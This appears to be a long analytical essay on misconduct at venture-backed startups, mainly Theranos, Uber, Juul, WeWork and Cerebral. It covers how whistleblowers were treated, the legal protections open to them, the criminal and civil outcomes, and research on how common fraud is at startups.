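WeWork had one notable safety problem. On October 14, 2019, it told tenants that about 1,600 phone booths in its American and Canadian offices might have high levels of formaldehyde, a gas that irritates the eyes and can cause cancer after long exposure. It removed another 700 for testing, for a total of about 2,300. The company blamed the manufacturer in a statement quoted in ABC News' *WeWork takes more than 2,000 phone booths out of service* (2019).

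No published evidence shows that WeWork furnished its offices too quickly. A faulty glue or wood panel could cause the same problem at a company growing slowly. Investigators would need to know how WeWork chose the booths and whether it skipped any tests to open on time.

The company's response is a clearer reason for concern. Leaked emails obtained by Business Insider showed that in August a tenant had reported eye irritation, light-headedness and nausea among people using the booths. Tenants said WeWork did not tell them to avoid the booths until October. The company may have needed some of that time to test the air, but it could have warned people while it waited for the results.

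### Why disclosure worked

WeWork's main investors could have known most of what was in the prospectus before it was published. Benchmark had been on the board for seven years, and large shareholders could ask about loans and leases. WeWork had also confidentially given the SEC a draft in December 2018, eight months before the public saw the prospectus.

*Who "Leaked" WeWork's Comment Letter (& Response)?* (2019) reports that the SEC's letters stayed private during the attempted listing and leaked only later, so its objections were not what alarmed the public. Publishing the company's accounts mattered because WeWork needed money from people who owed Neumann nothing and could refuse to buy, whereas the existing investors already had billions of dollars tied up in the company. The timing was also bad, since Uber's shares had fallen after its listing in May and investors had become warier of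 companies with large losses.

*Excessive Risk-Taking and Founder Friendly VCs* (Banerjee and Szydlowski, 2023) offers a theoretical reason to be cautious about arguing that investors should have supervised Neumann more closely years earlier. In its model, a founder who fears dismissal recommends risky projects, even bad ones, because investors are less likely to replace someone whose project might make a fortune. A promise to interfere less can therefore reduce risk-taking. But Neumann was hard to dismiss and still expanded very aggressively, so this fear probably doesn't explain much of what happened at WeWork. The model also predicts that founders with more equity will take fewer bad risks, and Neumann had reportedly raised more than $700 million by selling shares and borrowing.

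Disclosure worked well for WeWork's problems because investors were reading about their own likely losses. It is much less reliable when the danger is to other people. Uber went public while it was publicly known to be under criminal investigation, and Altria bought a stake in Juul when youth vaping was already a national concern.

A prospectus also may not contain the facts that matter for safety. Financial accounts would not have shown that Uber's test cars had only one operator, or that Theranos's machines kept failing their quality checks. Someone with the power to stop the work had to inspect the cars' safeguards or the laboratory's records.

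## Whistleblowers and how their employers responded

Employees knew about the failed quality checks at Theranos and the lone operators in Uber's test cars long before the public did. Some complained to managers or directors, and others went to a regulator, a journalist or a court. The evidence is best for Theranos, because several of the people involved later testified under oath.

### Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung at Theranos

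Tyler Shultz met Elizabeth Holmes in 2011 at the home of his grandfather George Shultz, a former secretary of state who sat on the Theranos board. He worked at Theranos as an intern and then full time. He found that results varied widely when the company retested the same blood, and that it routinely dropped outlying values from the reports meant to show its tests worked. KQED reported that he first complained to Holmes, who sent him to the vice president in charge of biostatistics.

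In March 2014 he wrote to New York's public-health laboratory under the alias Colin Ramirez. He said Theranos might be manipulating its proficiency tests (PT), outside checks of a laboratory's accuracy. An official replied that this sounded like "a form of PT cheating", according to the Wall Street Journal's first article on the company's problems, *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (Carreyrou, 2015). New York received a formal complaint in April and forwarded it to CMS, the federal laboratory regulator.

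On April 11, Shultz emailed Holmes that Theranos had doctored research and ignored failed quality checks. According to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*, Holmes forwarded the email to Sunny Balwani, the company's president, who belittled Shultz's grasp of mathematics and laboratory science. Shultz resigned after eight months as a full-time employee.

Erika Cheung had an entry-level job in Theranos's laboratory. In a talk transcribed in Amara's *Theranos, whistleblowing and speaking truth to power*, she described checking one of the company's machines with a sample for a prostate cancer test, whose known value was 0.2. The machine gave 8.9, then 5.1, then 0.5, and only the last was within the allowed range. When checks failed, staff deleted data points until the results looked acceptable, a practice she testified had "no rules", according to KTVU's *Elizabeth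 Holmes Trial*. She took her concerns to Balwani and came away believing that she had to process patients' samples "without question" to keep her job.

Cheung and Shultz then had dinner with his grandfather George Shultz, a Theranos director, and told him that the company's demonstrations were fake. He answered that the experts he had brought in expected the device to revolutionize health care. Cheung quit the next day. George Shultz also told his grandson that Holmes had assured him the company exceeded all regulatory standards (NPR's *Theranos whistleblower celebrated Elizabeth Holmes verdict by 'popping champagne'* (2022)). He had heard from two eyewitnesses but relied on the word of the person they were accusing, much as the company's investors did.

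Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director, resigned that November because he felt "pressured to vouch for results" he did not trust. Theranos replaced him with Balwani's dermatologist, who visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours that year, according to the prosecutors' appeal brief (Colthurst, Yelovich and Volkar, 2023, *Brief for the United States as Appellee*). Rosendorff no longer had to approve bad results, but his departure left patients with even less protection.

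### The lawyers and private investigators

In the spring of 2015 Holmes and Balwani learned that John Carreyrou, the Journal reporter, was investigating them. By May they had identified Shultz, Cheung and Rosendorff as his sources. The prosecutors wrote that Holmes tried to silence all three by threatening to sue them.

Lawyers confronted Shultz at his grandfather's house and asked him to sign legal papers, though accounts of the papers differ. According to KRWG's *Elizabeth Holmes grilled by prosecutors on witness stand*, Theranos wanted him to swear that he had never spoken to the Journal and to name the employees who had. *The Theranos Whistleblower*, a teaching case by Skeet, Lee and Cabral, says the company wanted him to admit talking to the newspaper. Shultz said that he and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees, and that he and his grandfather communicated mainly through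 lawyers (SFist, 2016).

Theranos also paid two private investigators $150,000 to follow Shultz and Cheung, according to invoices described in Fox Business' *The Elizabeth Holmes trial*. A man waited in a car all day at Cheung's new workplace to hand her a letter from David Boies, the company's outside lawyer (BNN Bloomberg, 2021). In it, Boies told her to stop disclosing trade secrets and making "false and defamatory" statements. At Holmes's sentencing, Shultz's father said his son had begun sleeping with a knife under his pillow (Fortune, 2023).

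The pressure extended beyond former employees. A lawyer threatened to sue the widow of Ian Gibbons, a Theranos scientist, after she spoke to the Journal. The company also visited some of the patients and health care providers Carreyrou had interviewed and asked them to sign prepared statements that he had misrepresented them. Two signed and one refused. Holmes appealed to Rupert Murdoch, who controlled the Journal's publisher and had invested more than $100 million in Theranos, but he declined to intervene.

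Holmes admitted that the company had "totally messed it up", but she denied retaliating against Shultz and Cheung and said her main concern had been trade secrets. Her lawyers pointed out that the human resources department had twice tried to reach Cheung before Boies sent his letter, Courthouse News reported. A company can reasonably remind former employees of a confidentiality agreement, but it is harder to see how following them protected any secrets.

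The defense also argued that Cheung was a junior employee who had seen little of the company in her roughly six months there. That was a fair reason to doubt that she could say what Holmes knew or intended. But a junior employee could still see that a machine had given three very different results for one sample, and the CMS inspection later found similar problems. On the witness stand, Holmes would not agree that Cheung had been right, though she said she wished the company had "listened to her". Prosecutors wrote that Holmes conceded elsewhere in her testimony that the CMS report vindicated Cheung's and Shultz's concerns about quality control.

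### How the complaints reached an inspector

The letter from Boies backfired because it frightened Cheung into calling a lawyer, who advised her for free and suggested that she report Theranos to a regulator. She said she had not thought of this before, and that she then took a month to write the complaint. CMS received a former employee's complaint in September 2015, according to Reuters' *U.S. health regulators probe Theranos complaints* (2015), and CMS inspectors arrived the same month.

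CMS called the inspection a "recertification and complaint survey", so the laboratory may have been due for a visit anyway. The inspectors could still have learned from Cheung's letter what to look for. By contrast, the inspection began about 17 months after New York received Shultz's complaint. New York had taken the complaint seriously and sent it to the right agency, but the laboratory kept running hundreds of thousands of tests a year.

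Theranos had already stopped using the Edison, its own machine, by July 2015, so Cheung's complaint did not take the machine out of use. But the inspection led the company to void the 50,000 to 60,000 Edison results it had given patients.

Carreyrou's newspaper article reached people whom the regulator had not warned. Several trial witnesses called it pivotal to their understanding of the technology, and Balwani and Holmes discussed how upset Walgreens was to learn of the problems from the press. Carreyrou said he could not have broken the story without Rosendorff, Shultz and Cheung.

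Shultz, who later founded his own biotechnology startup, does not put all the blame on Holmes. He told NPR that investors sometimes tell him to multiply a realistic revenue projection by two, four or even ten. "I could see how this environment could create an Elizabeth Holmes," he said. He has more reason than most people to blame her alone, so his opinion is useful evidence that investors do press founders to exaggerate, though most founders under that pressure do not commit fraud.

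### Robbie Miller's email to Uber

Robbie Miller managed testing operations in Uber's self-driving group. On March 13, 2018, five days before the Tempe crash, he sent an 890-word email about safety to the group's leaders and company lawyers (Corbett 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). According to Gizmodo Australia, the recipients included Eric Meyhofer, who led the group, and Jon Thomason, its vice president of software.

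Miller, a manager at Uber, wrote that its test cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's behavior or the technology. He said that after a car swerved onto a sidewalk in Pittsburgh, the incident was "essentially ignored" for days until he raised it with other managers (The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says*). He also thought some operators lacked proper training or vetting, and he proposed putting a second person back in each car (Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*, 2018).

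Miller wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). That would be about 14 cases in a month, whereas the incidents counted in the federal investigation of the Tempe crash averaged only about two a month. The federal count covered only cars driving themselves, however, and Miller may have included scrapes that happened while a person was driving.

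Uber's managers had only three full working days between the email and the crash, which happened on a Sunday night. They could have paused testing in that time, but they could not have hired and trained a second operator for every car, so the email does not prove that they would have ignored Miller. Still, Miller had told them that the missing second operator was a danger and had proposed the right remedy, which Uber adopted only after the crash.

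Miller sent the email shortly before leaving for another job, so Uber had little power to punish him. The public learned of it only when The Information, a technology news site, published it in December 2018.

### Susan Fowler and Mark MacGann

Susan Fowler, an engineer at Uber, also complained internally before going public. In an essay on her personal website on February 19, 2017, she wrote that her manager had propositioned her over the company's chat system on her first day with his team. She sent screenshots to human resources. She said the department told her he would get only a warning because this was his first offense and he was a high performer. She later met other women who said they had reported him too. She also wrote that another manager threatened to fire her for complaining.

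Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, called the behavior that former engineer Susan Fowler described "abhorrent" and ordered an investigation. By June 2017 a law firm had reviewed 215 complaints from Uber's staff, and the company had fired more than 20 people. In 2019 Uber agreed to pay $4.4 million to settle a federal charge of harassment and retaliation.

Fowler said soon after publishing that people were contacting her acquaintances in search of damaging information. Uber denied any involvement.

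Mark MacGann, Uber's former chief lobbyist in Europe, identified himself in July 2022 as the source of the Uber Files. Uber said he was in no position to speak credibly about the company. He had helped carry out the lobbying he exposed, and he had been in a legal dispute with Uber over pay. Those are good reasons to treat his recollections carefully, but his case rested mostly on the company's messages and documents. Most of the managers involved had left by then, so the leak informed the public much more than it changed Uber.

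### The lawsuits against Juul and Cerebral

Siddharth Breja, a former senior finance executive at Juul, sued the company in October 2019. He alleged that it had shipped about a million contaminated mint pods, refused to recall them or warn customers, and fired him in March 2019 for objecting. His complaint did not say what the contaminant was. Juul called the claims baseless. It said the pods had met its specifications and that it had dismissed Breja over his performance as a leader. His allegations remain unproven.

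Matthew Truebe, a former product and engineering executive at Cerebral, sued the company in April 2022, saying it had fired him for raising concerns that included duplicate patient accounts and a plan to prescribe stimulants to every patient with ADHD. Cerebral denied his claims. Its later admissions to prosecutors support much of what he said about its practices, but they do not show why it fired him.

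### Which channel led to a change

| Disclosure | Channel | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shultz and Cheung, early 2014 | Managers and a director | Theranos dismissed their concerns | No known correction |
| Shultz, April 2014 | State regulator | CMS inspection | 17 months |
| Cheung, September 2015 | Federal regulator | CMS inspection, then loss of the laboratory's certificate | Under a month, then 10 months |
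| Fowler, February 2017 | Public essay | Chief executive's resignation | 4 months |
| Miller, March 2018 | Managers and lawyers | Second operator restored, after a fatal crash | 9 months |
| Breja, October 2019 | Court | No known recall | Not applicable |
| Truebe, April 2022 | Court | Chief executive's dismissal | About 1 month |
| MacGann, July 2022 | Press | Public criticism of earlier conduct | Years after the events |

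Changes that followed a disclosure were not always caused by it. Cerebral's chief executive, for example, was already under pressure from journalists and colleagues when Truebe sued. Fowler's essay set off one of several scandals that weakened Kalanick.

Internal complaints had the worst results, but these cases understate how well they work. When a manager listens and fixes a problem, the employee has no reason to call a reporter, and nobody outside the company hears about it. Cerebral's clinicians partly resisted its prescription targets, which shows that internal objections can work.

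Public exposure worked faster than regulators did, except when Cheung's complaint reached CMS. But journalists could not close a laboratory, and the regulator that had that power was slow to use it until 2015.

### What the law protected

Theranos accused Shultz of leaking trade secrets and breaking his confidentiality agreement. Courts generally will not let such an agreement stop someone from reporting a crime to the government, but a former employee who is threatened must still pay a lawyer to make that argument, as the Shultz family did. In 2016 Congress gave immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity came too late for Shultz and Cheung, and it does not cover talking to journalists.

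California law protected employees who reported suspected violations to the government and, from January 2014, to their own managers. This protection was more useful against being fired than against what Theranos did to Shultz and Cheung. Both had resigned a year before its investigators began following them.

Federal law protected whistleblowers less at startups than at public companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 mainly covers employees of publicly traded companies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies that defraud investors, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that its protection against retaliation applies only to people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee who told only a manager or a laboratory inspector did not qualify for that protection.

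Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Startup cases can fall below that threshold. The SEC's penalties against the insurance startup Zenefits and its founder came to about $984,000, so a tip that led to that case alone would have earned nothing. Holmes's settlement with the SEC included a fine of $500,000. An SEC rule forbids companies, including private ones, from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency, but it does not cover contact with other regulators.

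Miller's position shows a different gap in legal protection. Most whistleblower laws protect employees only if they reasonably believed that their employer was breaking a law. Arizona allowed Uber's tests, and no rule there required a second operator, so an employee who warned that one operator was too few would have had little protection. A federal law protects employees of vehicle manufacturers who report safety defects, but it is unclear whether it would have covered employees of a company testing experimental software in modified Volvos.

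Many employment contracts also required private arbitration, where a paid arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. The hearings are normally closed, so employees may never learn of one another's complaints. Fowler urged the Supreme Court to limit these contracts, but in 2018 the Court upheld employers' right to make workers bring their claims one by one. Uber stopped requiring arbitration for individual harassment claims that May, and Congress let all workers take sexual harassment claims to court in 2022, but neither change covered complaints about dangerous products.

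### How often employees expose fraud, and what it costs them

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees did so in 17% of the cases, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%.

In 82% of the study's cases with a named employee, the employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. The rate for all whistleblowers is probably lower, because the study includes only frauds that became public and an employee who stays anonymous is harder to punish.

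Surveys of ordinary workers give very different figures for retaliation. In those by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, the share of people reporting misconduct who said they had suffered retaliation rose from 21% for 2013 to 79% for 2020. Retaliation is unlikely to have become almost four times as common in seven years, so changes in the survey probably explain some of the increase. These surveys also count much milder treatment than the use of private investigators or threats of lawsuits.

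Rewards seem to encourage people to come forward. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. In other industries, employees exposed 14%. Health care differs in many other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

The study's cases came from shareholder lawsuits against listed companies, so it would have missed Theranos. The rate at private startups could be higher, because fewer outsiders watch them and an employee may be the only person able to notice a fraud. It could also be lower, because employees often hold shares that would lose their value if the fraud became public.

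## Who was punished and who paid

Elizabeth Holmes and Sunny Balwani of Theranos went to prison. No executive of Uber or Juul did, although a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian and Juul's e-cigarettes addicted many teenagers.

| Case | Individuals | Company | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos | Holmes: 135 months in prison, later cut to 123. Balwani: 155 months | Closed in 2018 | Their shares became worthless |
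| Uber's fatal test crash | Test operator: three years' probation | No charges; private settlement with relatives | No known penalty |
| Uber's concealed data breach | Chief security officer: three years' probation and a $50,000 fine | No prosecution; $148 million to the states | No known penalty |
| Juul | No known criminal charges | About $3 billion in settlements | Altria paid $235 million and lost nearly all of its $12.8 billion investment |
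| WeWork | No known criminal charges; founder left with a large payout | Bankrupt in 2023 | SoftBank lost billions |

The smaller startups ranged just as widely, from the civil penalty that Zenefits' founder paid to the six-year sentence for the founder of Done.

### Two juries, two verdicts

Holmes and Balwani faced the same twelve fraud and conspiracy charges. The judge separated their trials after Holmes said that Balwani had abused her during their relationship. The appendix to Balwani's petition to the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) sets out how the two juries decided:

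| Charges | Holmes | Balwani |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to defraud investors | Guilty | Guilty |
| Three frauds on investors who bought shares in late 2013 | Jury could not agree | Guilty |
| Three frauds on investors who bought shares in 2014 | Guilty | Guilty |
| Conspiracy to defraud patients | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Four frauds on patients | Not guilty on three; prosecutors dropped one | Guilty |

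One jury convicted Balwani of defrauding Theranos patients, and another acquitted Holmes of defrauding them. Balwani oversaw the patient laboratory, and the evidence tied him to sending out wrong results and to buying advertisements for the company's testing centers in Arizona. Holmes was less directly involved in either. The main charge was wire fraud, a scheme to get money or property by lying, so prosecutors had to prove that she meant to cheat patients out of what they paid. Proof that she was careless about their health would not have been enough, and her acquittal therefore doesn't mean that the jurors trusted the tests.

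Balwani argued on appeal that prosecutors should not have used errors from ordinary laboratory machines, such as the false HIV result, because the charges concerned Theranos's own technology. The judges disagreed because they read the charges as covering the accuracy of the company's tests on any machine.

### How the court measured the crime

Investors' losses determined most of the recommended sentence, even for Balwani. Federal sentencing guidelines assign levels to each crime and recommend a prison term based on the total. Wire fraud starts at 7. The judge added 24 levels for a loss of $120 million and 2 because there were at least ten victims, all of them investors. The total was 33, for which the guidelines recommend 135 to 168 months for a first offender.

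Without the 24 levels for the loss, the range would have been 4 to 10 months. The guidelines also allow 2 extra levels for recklessly risking death or serious injury, but the total of 33 doesn't include them. Balwani's range was the same as Holmes's, although only he was convicted of defrauding patients. His sentence was 20 months longer than hers, which may partly reflect those convictions.

The judge also ordered the two to pay victims $452 million in restitution. Each is liable for the full amount until the victims have received it. The order covers twelve investors, who lost about $397.5 million, and two retailers, Walgreens ($40 million) and Safeway ($14.5 million), but no patients. Rupert Murdoch, who had declined to stop his newspaper's reporting on Theranos, is due about $125 million. He and two other investors, RDV Corporation and Peer Ventures Group, account for 80% of the investors'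 total. Richard Kovacevich, who sat on the Theranos board, is due $4.1 million.

The restitution is much larger than the $120 million loss used for sentencing because only the sentencing figure excludes what the investors' shares were still worth after the fraud came to light. The appeals court said the judge should have considered a similar reduction for restitution, but it upheld the full amount because the investors had been unable to sell their shares.

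They are unlikely to recover much of it from the defendants. Balwani must pay at least $25 a quarter while he is in prison. After his release, he must pay his fine at $1,000 a month or 10% of his earnings, whichever is greater. At $1,000 a month, repaying $452 million would take more than 37,000 years. The government can collect more than these minimums by seizing other assets, but few people could ever pay $452 million.

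Patients got money in other ways. Theranos agreed in 2017 to refund its Arizona customers $4.65 million, or about $60 each. The main source of compensation was Walgreens, which had exposed customers to the fraud and was also a victim of it. In 2023 it agreed to pay $44 million to settle a class action by people who had bought Theranos tests.

### The appeals and the shorter sentence

The appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025, but it agreed with the defendants that three former laboratory directors had given what amounted to expert opinions without the checks that federal courts require for experts. The judges called any error harmless, partly because all three would easily have qualified as experts.

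Investor fraud was easier to prosecute in the Theranos case partly because prosecutors could prove much of it without proving anything about blood tests. Kingshuk Das, the laboratory director who had reviewed quality-control data for the company's Edison machine, testified that the machine was unreliable. But the jury did not need his evidence to find that Elizabeth Holmes had lied about revenue or about the company's dealings with the military or drug companies.

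Balwani asked the Supreme Court to review his case in May 2026. The government waived its right to respond, and the justices scheduled the petition for their September 28 conference, according to the Court's public docket, *Ramesh Sunny Balwani, Petitioner v. United States* (2026). They declined to hear the case, Law360 reported in *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*.

Holmes had more success in the trial court, where the judge cut her sentence from 135 months to 123 on March 26, 2026, under a 2023 change to the guidelines that helps some first-time offenders. She qualified partly because the judge found no evidence that her investors had suffered financial hardship, according to InvestmentNews' *Federal court cuts Holmes sentence after finding no investor suffered hardship* (2026). In effect, she benefited from having defrauded people who could afford the loss.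 The judge wrote that the reduction "does not diminish the enormity of Holmes's crimes", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elizabeth Holmes Gets a Year Knocked Off Her Prison Term* (2026). Balwani's amended judgment of the same day kept his sentence at 155 months.

Holmes also asked the Trump administration in 2025 to commute her sentence. The request was still pending in January 2026, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026). She is due to move to a halfway house in Texas on August 23, 2027, after about four years and three months in prison (ABC News, *Elizabeth Holmes scheduled to move to halfway house in August 2027*, 2026). WPXI's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes will transfer to halfway house in 2027* (2026) gives her release date as February 22, 2030.

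### Uber's employees and Uber itself

Prosecutors charged the operator in the Tempe crash with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to a lesser crime, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

Uber faced no charges. The local county attorney had worked with the company on a campaign against drunk driving, so the case went to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor in a neighboring county. In March 2019 she announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The NTSB published its findings about Uber's weak safety culture eight months later, and no prosecutor is known to have reconsidered the decision in light of them. Uber had settled with Elaine Herzberg's daughter and husband within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed amount.

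The concealed data breach ended similarly, except that a senior executive was convicted. In 2016 hackers took data on about 57 million of Uber's customers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies' privacy promises, was already investigating an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, the security chief who later announced the limits on Greyball, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the commission and concealing a felony. He received probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

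Uber avoided prosecution under its 2022 agreement by admitting that its staff had hidden the breach and by helping prosecutors with the case against Sullivan. Its new managers had also disclosed the breach in 2017, soon after learning of it, and the company had paid the states $148 million. Rewarding that behavior makes sense, because a company that expects the same punishment either way has little reason to confess. But it also lets a company improve its own position by helping to convict an employee.

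Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time of the breach, never faced charges over it. By the end of 2019 he had left the board and sold more than $2.5 billion of the company's stock.

### Adding up Juul's settlements

Juul's settlements are easy to count twice, because press reports often give the total for a large agreement and then add its parts.

- In 2022 Juul agreed to pay $438.5 million to 33 states and Puerto Rico.
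- In 2023 it agreed to pay $462 million to another group of six states and Washington, D.C.
- In December 2022 it settled more than 5,000 lawsuits by individuals, school districts, local governments and Native American tribes. The press put the cost at $1.7 billion. The agreement also ended these plaintiffs' claims against Juul's officers and directors.

Together these come to about $2.6 billion, and separate deals with other states account for most of the rest of the $3 billion.

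That total probably already includes a nationwide class action by Juul's customers. Courthouse News' *Judge grants final approval to $300 million class action settlement* puts Juul's share at $255 million and Altria's at $45,531,250. Those amounts are exactly 15% of $1.7 billion and exactly 19.375% of the $235 million that Altria agreed in 2023 to pay to settle its own Juul lawsuits. Such exact percentages suggest that the lawyers divided up the two larger settlements, so adding the class action to them would probably count the same money twice.

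The class action compensated people for what they had spent on Juul, not for becoming addicted. Customers had submitted more than 14 million claims, but the court expected only about 2 million to be valid. Valid claims would receive an average of about $150 each, before lawyers' fees. Anyone without receipts could get at most $300. People injured by vaping had to seek compensation through the other lawsuits.

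Juul's early shareholders had already made a great deal of money by then. Altria had paid $12.8 billion, more than four times the later settlements, and Juul passed much of it on to its existing shareholders and employees. In late 2022, two early investors, Nicholas Pritzker and Riaz Valani, reportedly helped finance a rescue that kept Juul out of bankruptcy. Both were directors whom plaintiffs had accused. They may have been protecting their remaining shares, but the rescue also left Juul able to pay its victims.

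Altria lost far more as an investor in Juul than as a defendant. By the end of 2022 it valued its stake at $250 million, a loss of about $12.5 billion. Its $235 million settlement was less than 2% of that loss. Fear of losing that much could make an investor much more careful than fear of a lawsuit. But Altria lost money largely because it bought near the peak, and the shareholders who cashed out in 2018 avoided most of the fall.

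### Why victims rarely reach the investors

Limited liability usually stops victims from collecting from a fund. A court can set this protection aside ("piercing the corporate veil"), but normally only if the owner has abused the company's separate existence, for example by treating the company's bank account as its own. Holding a large stake or appointing a director isn't enough.

A victim can also sue an investor for the investor's own wrongdoing, but usually has to prove that the investor knew what was happening and took part in it. Investors who believed a founder's lies can truthfully deny knowing, and those who suspected something may have avoided writing it down. The Supreme Court also ruled in 1994 that private plaintiffs in securities cases can't sue someone merely for helping another person commit fraud, although the SEC can.

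The claims against Juul's directors survived an early challenge because the plaintiffs alleged both control and knowledge. A fund with no board seat would be much harder to accuse of either. Investors already have commercial reasons to offer founders light oversight. The law may also give them a reason to stay ignorant, because an investor who asks about safety and then does nothing is in a worse legal position than one who never asked.

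Directors have a legal duty to monitor serious risks, but they owe it to the company and its shareholders. In 2015, three people died after eating products contaminated with the bacterium listeria from Blue Bell, an ice cream maker that was not a venture-backed startup. A shareholder sued the directors for having no system for overseeing food safety. The case settled for $60 million, which went to Blue Bell because the company counts as the injured party in such a lawsuit.

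Investors do get sued, though. The legal scholars Cable and Strauss found that about a quarter of active venture firms faced a lawsuit between 2014 and 2025. If each firm was active for all twelve years, its chance of being sued for the first time was a little over 2% a year. That is high enough for a firm to take seriously, but it covers the firm's whole portfolio, which may include dozens of companies. The figure also counts lawsuits regardless of outcome, and the plaintiff may be a founder or shareholder in a dispute over money, as at Good Technology, rather than someone a startup has hurt.

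### Is it worse to deceive investors than to endanger the public?

These outcomes seem to support the view that American law punishes deceiving investors more readily than endangering the public. Holmes's convictions all concerned investors, and the court ordered restitution to billionaires and retailers but not to patients. Even within Uber's self-driving project, the longest sentence went to its former leader, Anthony Levandowski, who got 18 months for stealing a trade secret from Google, a crime unrelated to Herzberg's death. President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it.

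The law evidently doesn't punish people simply for losing investors' money. WeWork's investors lost much more than those at Theranos, yet Adam Neumann faced no criminal charges. WeWork had disclosed its losses and his side deals, so its investors had made a bad decision but had not been deceived.

People who knowingly endanger the public can also go to prison. Done's executives went to prison for distributing stimulants illegally. Stewart Parnell, who ran the Peanut Corporation of America, received a 28-year sentence in 2015, more than twice as long as Balwani's. His company had shipped peanut products contaminated with salmonella, and nine people died. Emails showed that he knew about failed tests, and the company had sent customers false safety certificates.

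The punishments in these cases are better explained by whether prosecutors could prove deliberate deception than by who the victims were. Holmes, Balwani, Parnell and Sullivan all hid facts from someone entitled to know them. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had reduced its safety margins, but it did not have to lie to Arizona, which asked for almost no information. Juul sold a product that the FDA knowingly left on the market.

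In practice, investors still get more protection from this rule than patients or pedestrians do. A founder makes specific claims to investors, often in writing, and they then transfer a recorded sum of money. Someone hurt by a weak safeguard may never have received a promise from the company, and the harm may have several causes, as in Tempe. Because prosecutors have to prove a case beyond reasonable doubt, they will find it easier to charge the person who was looking at a phone than the managers who left that person alone in the car.

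Civil lawsuits partly fill this gap, because a plaintiff can win by proving carelessness without showing that anyone lied. But the company usually pays, often years later, and its insurance may cover part of the bill. By then, the managers who made the decision may have left with their shares.

Since 2008, British prosecutors have been able to charge an organization with corporate manslaughter when a gross failure in the way its senior managers run it causes a death. Under such a law, Uber's missing safety plan and unwatched videos would have been central evidence. A conviction would still have been uncertain, since most companies convicted under the British law have been small, which makes it easier to trace a failure to the people in charge.

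## What studies of many startups show

Uber, Theranos, Juul and WeWork became famous because they went wrong in public, while thousands of other startups raised venture money on similar terms in the same years without a scandal. Finding out whether venture funding makes misconduct more likely therefore requires comparing many companies, not just the famous ones.

*Venture Fraud*, by Dyck and colleagues, is the most comprehensive study so far. Its core sample grew from 550 cases in a November 2025 version to 614 in the February 2026 version and 654 in a later revision. The abstract of that later revision reports the same main conclusions but gives no percentages (Dyck and colleagues), so the figures below come from the February version unless otherwise stated.

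### Counting the cases

The researchers took the venture-backed startups listed in PitchBook, a commercial database of private companies, and searched for them and their founders in court records, government announcements and news reports. They kept American companies founded in 2000 or later and left out frauds that began long after a company had gone public.

| Source | Cases |
|---|---|
| Civil cases brought by the SEC | 124 |
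| Criminal cases brought by the Justice Department | 77 |
| Class actions by shareholders of newly listed companies | 204 |
| Other lawsuits that courts did not dismiss | 200 |
| Lawsuits that courts dismissed or plaintiffs withdrew | 85 |
| Allegations and investigations found only in the news | 17 |

Some cases appear in more than one of the first four rows, which together contain 512 separate cases. The last two rows bring the total to 614.

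Most of the alleged lies were about money. Of the SEC's cases, 70% involved false financial information and 24% involved false claims about a product. Investors were victims in 89% of those cases and the general public in 6.5%. In the criminal cases, the public's share was 22%.

The researchers left out bribery, antitrust and labor violations, and personal misconduct. Theranos is in the sample. Uber's fatal test crash would not qualify, but Benchmark's lawsuit accusing Travis Kalanick of fraud over board seats could. The sample can therefore miss startups that endangered the public and include some that endangered nobody but were sued for fraud by an investor.

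### How common fraud is

Among startups that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85% were ever involved in a detected fraud. The share committing fraud in a given year rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021. Dyck and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.96% a year for listed American companies. The detected rate is therefore no higher at startups, though fraud is probably harder to detect at a private company.

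The increase in fraud among venture-backed startups is more worrying than the level. Tougher enforcement could explain the increase only if regulators had singled out these startups, because over the same period the rate fell among private companies owned by buyout funds and fell or stayed flat among listed companies.

Startups that raised more in their first venture round were also accused more often. The rate was 1.2% for those that raised $5 million to $10 million and 2.4% for those that raised $50 million to $100 million. Large sums may tempt founders to lie, but they also make a company more visible and more worth suing.

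### The comparison of newly listed companies

Researchers can tell whether venture-backed companies commit more fraud than others only if both groups are about equally likely to be caught. Dyck and colleagues used 4,094 companies that went public between 2002 and 2024, all of which had to publish similar information and faced the same regulators and lawyers once listed. They counted class actions over alleged fraud that began within two years of the listing, assuming that problems surfacing so soon reflect how the company was run while private.

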